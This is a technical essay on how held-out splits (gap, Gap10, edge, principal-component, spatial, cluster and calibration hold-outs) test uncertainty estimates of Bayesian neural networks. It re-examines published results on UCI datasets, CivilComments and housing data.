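The share of naval test points inside the training hull falls from 99.6% in the reduced space to 1.3% when the calculation uses all 14 features. Yadav and colleagues describe the naval inputs as nearly two-dimensional. In the reduced space, thousands of training rows cover a nearly flat region, and almost every test point falls inside it. With all 14 features, the hull is extremely thin in the remaining directions, so a tiny deviation in any of them puts a point outside. Both figures are correct, so whether the naval split tests interpolation depends on the choice of coordinates. The thin directions may matter, because they probably contain part of the information about wear.

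These figures are for standard splits, and a gap split would need its own count. A point inside the hull can also be far from the training data, like the centre of the ring in Lorsung's experiment. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a model may predict a point just outside the hull, near known points, better than one inside it where data are sparse. The paper still expects points outside the hull to be harder in most practical cases. For in-between uncertainty, distance along the features that matter seems more useful than hull membership.

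### Checks before trusting a split

Ties are the easiest thing to check. The tester can count how many held-out rows have a value of the cut feature that also occurs in the training data. For height in the energy dataset, all 256 do. The tester should remove constant columns before the benchmark starts, and should either cut features with only a few values between whole groups of equal values or not cut them at all.

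The test sets are also easy to compare with one another. If two splits share nearly all their held-out rows, as the compactness and surface area splits do, they should count as one split.

To see whether a gap opens in the full input space, the tester can measure the distance from each held-out row to its nearest training row, then repeat this for a random split with the same training and test set sizes. If the two median distances are nearly equal, the held-out band is hardly a gap in those coordinates. Dividing each feature by its length scale from a Gaussian process makes the comparison more meaningful, because irrelevant features then contribute little to the distance. The tester should fit the Gaussian process only to the outer rows, so that the outputs in the band stay unseen.

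A simple way to test relevance is to train a model on a standard split, shuffle the cut feature's column in the test rows and measure how much the error grows. Related features have to be shuffled together. If a model uses both naval torque columns, shuffling one may increase the error only slightly because the other still carries the same information. If the error grows little, this suggests that narrow intervals in the band may be justified.

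The last check is to fit a simple baseline, such as linear regression or an average of the nearest neighbours, to the outer rows and compare its error in the band with its error on reserved outer rows. If the error doesn't rise, the band is easy to predict, and a good log-likelihood there is weak evidence of in-between uncertainty. If the error is much larger in the band, the outer regions are a poor guide to it, so a good model should give wide intervals there.

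This check uses the outputs in the held-out band, so testers should run it before scoring the methods they are comparing. A tester who already knows which splits a favourite method fails could easily find a reason to discard them. Publishing the results for every split, including the discarded ones, lets readers see whether that happened.

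## Narrower gaps, edge cuts and other held-out regions

Testers can also narrow the held-out band, move it to the end of a feature's range, or hold out a place, a cluster or a group instead. A bad score means something different in each case.

### Holding out the middle tenth

Gap10, the version of the gap split in *ELBOing Stein*, tests on the middle 10% of the rows, so the training set is as large as in a standard split. But the gap is much narrower, spanning 0.25 standard deviations of a bell-shaped feature, compared with 0.86 for the middle third. In the earlier Gaussian process example with a length scale of 1, shrinking the gap by the same factor lowers the model's standard deviation in the middle of the gap from 0.59 to 0.06. A lack of in-between uncertainty therefore hurts a model's score much less.

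Ties also matter more with a narrower gap, because the training set can keep rows with the same feature values as the held-out rows. In the energy dataset, every value of every feature occurs in at least 48 rows, and the held-out band of 77 rows never contains all the rows with any one value. In the naval dataset, each of the nine ship speeds has 1,326 rows. A cut by speed takes all 1,193 held-out rows from the middle speed and leaves 133 rows at that speed for training.

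The paper uses networks with 50 ReLU units and reports the negative log-likelihood, so lower values are better. Its own method, Stein mixture inference (SMI), approximates the posterior with several distributions that a repulsion term pushes apart. The table shows four of the six methods.

| Dataset and split | MAP | Mean-field | SMI | NUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, standard | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
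| Energy, Gap10 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Naval, standard | −4.5 | −3.4 | −3.8 | −3.2 |
| Naval, Gap10 | −4.5 | −3.4 | −3.9 | 1,094.6 |
| Wine, standard | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 27.0 |
| Wine, Gap10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 62.8 |
| Yacht, standard | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Yacht, Gap10 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

MAP collapsed on naval in 2019, but here its score doesn't change. One reason is that every speed stays in the training data. Another is the prior on the noise, a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 0.1 on one over the noise variance. With n training rows, the most probable noise variance is

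$$\sigma^2=\frac{\text{sum of squared training errors}+0.2}{n}$$

For naval's 10,741 training rows, the standard deviation can't fall below √(0.2/10,741), or 0.0043, even if the network fits perfectly. A model with that standard deviation and no errors would score −4.5, which is what MAP scored. The 2019 networks predicted a standard deviation of about 0.0008. Even with a standard deviation of 0.0043, their typical gap error of about 0.034 would give a poor score of about 26. MAP's errors in the Gap10 band must have been below about 0.002, so the narrower gap was also much easier.

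At least part of MAP's jump from 2.2 to 78.9 on yacht may come from tuning rather than from the gap. The paper used separately tuned learning rates for the two kinds of split, and MAP's rate on yacht was 100 times higher for Gap10 than for the standard splits. SVGD, which represents the posterior with a handful of individual networks, had a tenfold higher rate and went from 1.9 to 194.0. The three methods whose learning rates stayed the same worsened by at most 1.3 nats. On kin8nm, MAP did better in the gap than on the standard splits (−1.1 against −0.5), again with a higher learning rate.

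SMI's energy result is easier to interpret because its learning rate was the same for both kinds of split. Its score rose from 0.8 to 12.6, with a spread of 19.1 across the eight splits, so a few splits probably account for most of the rise. The difficulty may come from combinations of features. If the sort keeps tied rows in file order, the cut by compactness removes most of the large-window rows for one building shape and most of the small-window rows for the next.

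### Why mean-field inference did not collapse

Mean-field inference had the worst failures in 2019, but under Gap10 it loses at most 0.4 nats on any dataset, probably because its networks fitted the data loosely everywhere. On the standard splits, they had the largest errors of the six methods on five of the nine datasets. On the energy dataset, their RMSE was 2.1, compared with 0.4 for MAP.

We can check this roughly by assuming that the model has no in-between uncertainty and gives every prediction in the band the same standard deviation, its RMSE on the standard splits. The table compares the resulting scores with the published ones for the six datasets where the published errors are precise enough.

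| Dataset | RMSE, standard | RMSE, Gap10 | Score with fixed width | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boston | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| concrete | 6.8 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| energy | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| power | 5.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| protein | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| yacht | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The two columns differ by at most 0.3 nats, so the published scores are about what a model with wide, constant error bars would get. On the naval dataset, the mean-field score of −3.4 is only slightly better than the −2.8 a model gets by always predicting the average compressor wear.

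The published totals don't separate noise from uncertainty about the weights, so wide noise may be only part of the explanation. In a one-dimensional experiment, the same paper fixed the noise at its true value. With 100 hidden units, mean-field inference gave intervals that were wide between the clusters but also too wide at the data. Excess uncertainty about the weights can therefore also keep a model from being overconfident in a gap.

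### When the reference sampler fails

NUTS is the paper's gold standard, and it had the best or joint best score on the standard splits of seven of the nine datasets. If the sampler converged on naval and wine, its failures there mean that the exact posterior is badly overconfident, and the network or the prior is at fault. If it did not converge, the scores are little evidence about the posterior.

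The errors support the second explanation. Always predicting the average wine quality gives an RMSE of about 0.8, the standard deviation of the scores. NUTS did worse, with an RMSE of 1.0, even on the standard wine splits, which have no gap. On naval, compressor wear runs from 0.95 to 1, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 0.98. NUTS had an average error of 0.7 on the gap splits. If the published spread of 0.7 is a standard deviation across splits, at least one split had an error above 1.2. A converged posterior is unlikely to have errors that large in a band so close to its training data.

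*ELBOing Stein* notes that NUTS converges much more slowly than the variational methods, but it doesn't report the number of chains, the warm-up length or any convergence diagnostic. It is therefore safer to treat the naval and wine results as suspect than to use them as a reference.

A tester can check convergence by running several chains from different starting weights and comparing their predictions. Predictions are better to compare than weights, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The comparison should include rows in the held-out band, since chains may agree on the training data and disagree in the gap. Suppose one chain predicts 5 for a band row and another predicts 9, each with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2 times the standard deviation within each chain, and this ratio should be close to 1 if the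 chains have converged.

### Holding out an edge

Yadav and colleagues held out one edge of the data for testing, taking roughly the top 10% of rows along one feature at a time. This gave 61 cuts across eight UCI datasets. They randomly split the remaining rows into training and validation sets three times for each cut, giving 183 conditions, and retrained every method on each.

All the models were transformers. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through, and hierarchical stochastic attention (HSA) builds randomness into the network during training. Yadav and colleagues' own method, stochastic attention, adds randomness to a trained network, with one setting that controls how much.

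For their main measure, they draw 19 predictions for each test row and count how many fall below the true output. With good calibration, all 20 possible counts are equally common. The score is the distance between the observed distribution of counts and that even distribution. It is 0 for a perfect match, about 0.23 if half the outputs lie above all 19 predictions and half lie below, and at most 0.475, when every output lies on the same side of all 19 predictions.

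Every single-model method did worse at the edges than on random splits, on all eight datasets. Without correction, HSA had the lowest average distance at 0.216, followed by stochastic attention at 0.224 and dropout at 0.225. Stochastic attention was best on 23 of the 61 cuts, more than any other method, though the margins were small.

They then corrected the other methods by temperature scaling, which multiplies the spread of all predictions by one constant, fitted here on validation rows from the interior. They did not rescale stochastic attention because its own setting was already tuned on those rows. After the correction, stochastic attention was best on only two of the 61 cuts. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true output beyond the edge.

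| Dataset | SWAG, scaled | Dropout, scaled | HSA, scaled | Stochastic attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power | 90% | 91% | 94% | 59% |
| kin8nm | 90% | 89% | 89% | 72% |
| concrete | 79% | 83% | 90% | 70% |
| protein | 92% | 90% | 93% | 46% |
| wine | 92% | 90% | 94% | 42% |
| yacht | 71% | 68% | 71% | 66% |
| naval | 69% | 33% | 59% | 27% |
| energy | 12% | 20% | 62% | 12% |

Recalibration's apparent success on the first five datasets came mostly from correcting errors that had little to do with the edge. On random wine splits, unscaled SWAG and dropout intervals covered only 26% and 24% of outputs. These intervals were too narrow everywhere, so interior rows were enough to detect the problem.

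On the energy dataset, SWAG's predictions beyond the edge were systematically too high or too low, which could not be detected from interior rows. Its distance before scaling was 0.475, the maximum, so practically every true output lay on the same side of all 19 predictions. A scaling constant fitted to interior rows could not make the intervals wide enough. HSA did better, with 62% coverage, but its intervals were 3.2 times as wide as those of stochastic attention.

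Training several networks may help more. MultiSWAG combines ten separately trained SWAG models, and Yadav and colleagues could run it on only 24 of the conditions. On those conditions, its average distance was 0.168, compared with 0.205 for stochastic attention. Most of the advantage came from the naval dataset, where its intervals covered 91% of outputs.

### Between the data and beyond them

Uncertainty should usually grow faster beyond the data than between two clusters, because observations beyond the data's edge constrain the function from only one side. In the Gaussian process example with observations at −1 and 1 and a length scale of 1, the standard deviation is 0.59 at x = 0 and 0.79 at x = 2, even though both inputs are one unit from the nearest observation.

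Some models' uncertainty can grow only in the outward direction. For example, a mean-field network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed input weights has convex variance, so it could pass an edge test and fail every gap test.

De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) directly compared extrapolation with interpolation in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*. They sorted each of eight UCI datasets along its first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most, and cut it at the 25th and 75th percentiles. They trained on the middle half to test extrapolation, then on the two outer quarters to test interpolation.

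MaxWEnt, the paper's own method, spreads the weights as widely as it can while keeping the training loss acceptable. The table gives the average AUROC, as a percentage, for using uncertainty to tell held-out rows from reserved rows in the training region. Random guessing gives 50.

| Method | Beyond the data | Between the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field network | 78.9 | 50.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 70.8 | 60.1 |
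| Ensemble of five | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| MaxWEnt, independent weights | 77.6 | 59.0 |
| MaxWEnt, correlated weights | 88.2 | 86.1 |

The mean-field network detected rows beyond the training data fairly well but did no better than chance on rows in the gap. On the naval dataset it scored 89.5 beyond the data and 22.8 in the gap, so it was usually more confident in the gap than in the training region. Adding correlations between the weights raised MaxWEnt's score by 11 points beyond the data and 27 points in the gap, which fits the earlier explanation of why networks with independent weights lose uncertainty in the gap.

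Each experiment ran only once, and not every dataset followed the pattern. On the energy dataset, the ensemble's AUROC was 81.0 for rows beyond the training data and 99.2 for rows between. A method with a high AUROC can also give intervals too wide to be useful. On ordinary test rows, correlated MaxWEnt's intervals were on average more than 50 times as wide as the ensemble's. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore recommend a clipped version for predictions and the full version for detecting unfamiliar rows.

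Cutting along a principal component removes the middle of several related features together, so it is more likely than a one-feature cut to open a gap in the full input space. But principal components are computed without using the output, and the direction of greatest spread may have little effect on it. This cut also gives only one gap per dataset.

The measured rise in uncertainty depends on which rows are used as the baseline. In the Gaussian process example, the standard deviation in the middle of the gap is about six times that at x = −1.1, just outside the gap. The standard deviation is zero at the fitted points, so measured against them the rise is infinite. Reserved rows from the outer regions are a fairer baseline because the model has not been fitted to them either.

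### Cuts by place

Neighbouring houses often have similar prices for reasons missing from the dataset, such as a good school nearby. In a random split, most test houses have neighbours in the training set, so prediction looks easier than it would be in a new area.

In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) sorted California housing data by longitude. They trained linear models on the eastern 50% of the rows, discarded the next 30% and tested on the western 20%. Discarding the middle strip reduces the correlation between training and test houses. An ordinary linear model fitted by minimizing absolute error was off by $127,000 on average, and their method, which also guards against unusual data, was off by $107,000. They scored only the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty estimates would have reflected its lower reliability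 in the west.

This design is an edge hold-out along longitude. The western test area has a different mix of coastal and inland houses, and the same features may also predict a different price there. Widening the strip doesn't isolate the effect of distance either. Chen and colleagues test on the western 50% of the rows when there is no strip, so widening it to 30% changes which houses they test as well as how far those houses are from the training data.

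Spatially blocked cross-validation divides a map into blocks and holds out whole blocks in turn. Chen and colleagues used it to tune their models within the eastern region. They laid a six-by-six grid over the region, which gave 34 blocks containing houses, and divided those blocks into three groups. Some held-out blocks lie between training blocks and others at the edge of the map, so the average score mixes the two kinds of prediction. Houses just outside a held-out block also stay in the training set unless the tester discards a strip around each block.

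### Clusters, groups and changes in the field

Leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation uses an algorithm to group similar rows, then holds out one group at a time. It can remove a region that no single feature defines. The result depends on the number of clusters and on how the tester scales the features. The held-out cluster may lie between the others or beyond them.

Some datasets have natural groups. A tester could hold out energy's 12 building shapes one at a time, with 64 rows each, or do the same with naval's nine ship speeds. The test sets would be about the size of those in Gap10, but the training data would contain no rows with the held-out shape or speed. Seven of the nine naval splits would test a speed between two others, and the other two would test the edges, at the slowest and fastest speeds.

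A model can do badly on a group even if that group is in the training data. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy separately for 16 combinations of identity and label. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 89.1% of comments correctly on average but only 2.2% in the worst group. A version of their method that gives extra weight to groups with high losses raised accuracy in the worst group to 51.6%, while average accuracy fell to 82.8%. This tests accuracy when the mix of groups changes, with no region missing from the training data.

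Testers can also hold out data from calibration alone. Yadav and colleagues did this with a weather model trained on all seasons. They left summer or winter out of the year used to calibrate the uncertainty, then tested on that season in later years. The standard methods' temperature parameters changed by at most 1.4%. Leaving out winter made stochastic attention's intervals too narrow and raised its calibration distance from 0.041 to 0.053, while leaving out summer changed nothing. The experiment shows how well calibration carries over to a season left out of calibration, but not how the model would perform on a season left out of training.

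Changes in the field can affect the labels too. De Mathelin and colleagues describe a traffic camera whose lens got wet after 17:30, hiding many of the cars. The human annotator counted only the visible ones. An ensemble predicted nearly the same count with high confidence, while MaxWEnt's predictions became very uncertain. Log-likelihood would probably favour the ensemble, because it compares predictions with the recorded count. MaxWEnt's wider intervals would be more useful to anyone who wants to know how many cars were really on the road.

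| Design | Region removed | Question it answers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | A random 10% of rows | How good are predictions on more data like these? | Regions without data |
| Gap split | The middle third of one feature | Does the model cope between two regions it has seen? | The smaller training set also affects the score |
| Gap10 | The middle tenth of one feature | Does it cope there with a full-sized training set? | The gap may be too narrow, or ties may close it |
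| Edge hold-out | The highest or lowest values of one feature | Does it cope beyond the data? | Overconfidence between clusters |
| Principal-component cut | The middle or outer half along the direction of greatest spread | Is uncertainty better beyond the data or between them? | The direction may not matter for the output |
| Longitude split | One end of the map, plus a discarded strip | Do predictions carry over to a new area? | The cause of an error, since the link between features and price may change too |
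| Spatial blocks | Whole blocks of a map | How good are predictions in unsampled areas? | Neighbours across block borders can make the test too easy |
| Leave-one-cluster-out | One group of similar rows | Does the model cope with a new kind of case? | The result depends on the clustering |
| Season left out of calibration | One season of calibration data | Does the calibration carry over? | The model has already trained on that season |
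| Field data | Whatever the training data lack | Does the model work under the new conditions? | Several causes may change together, including the labels |
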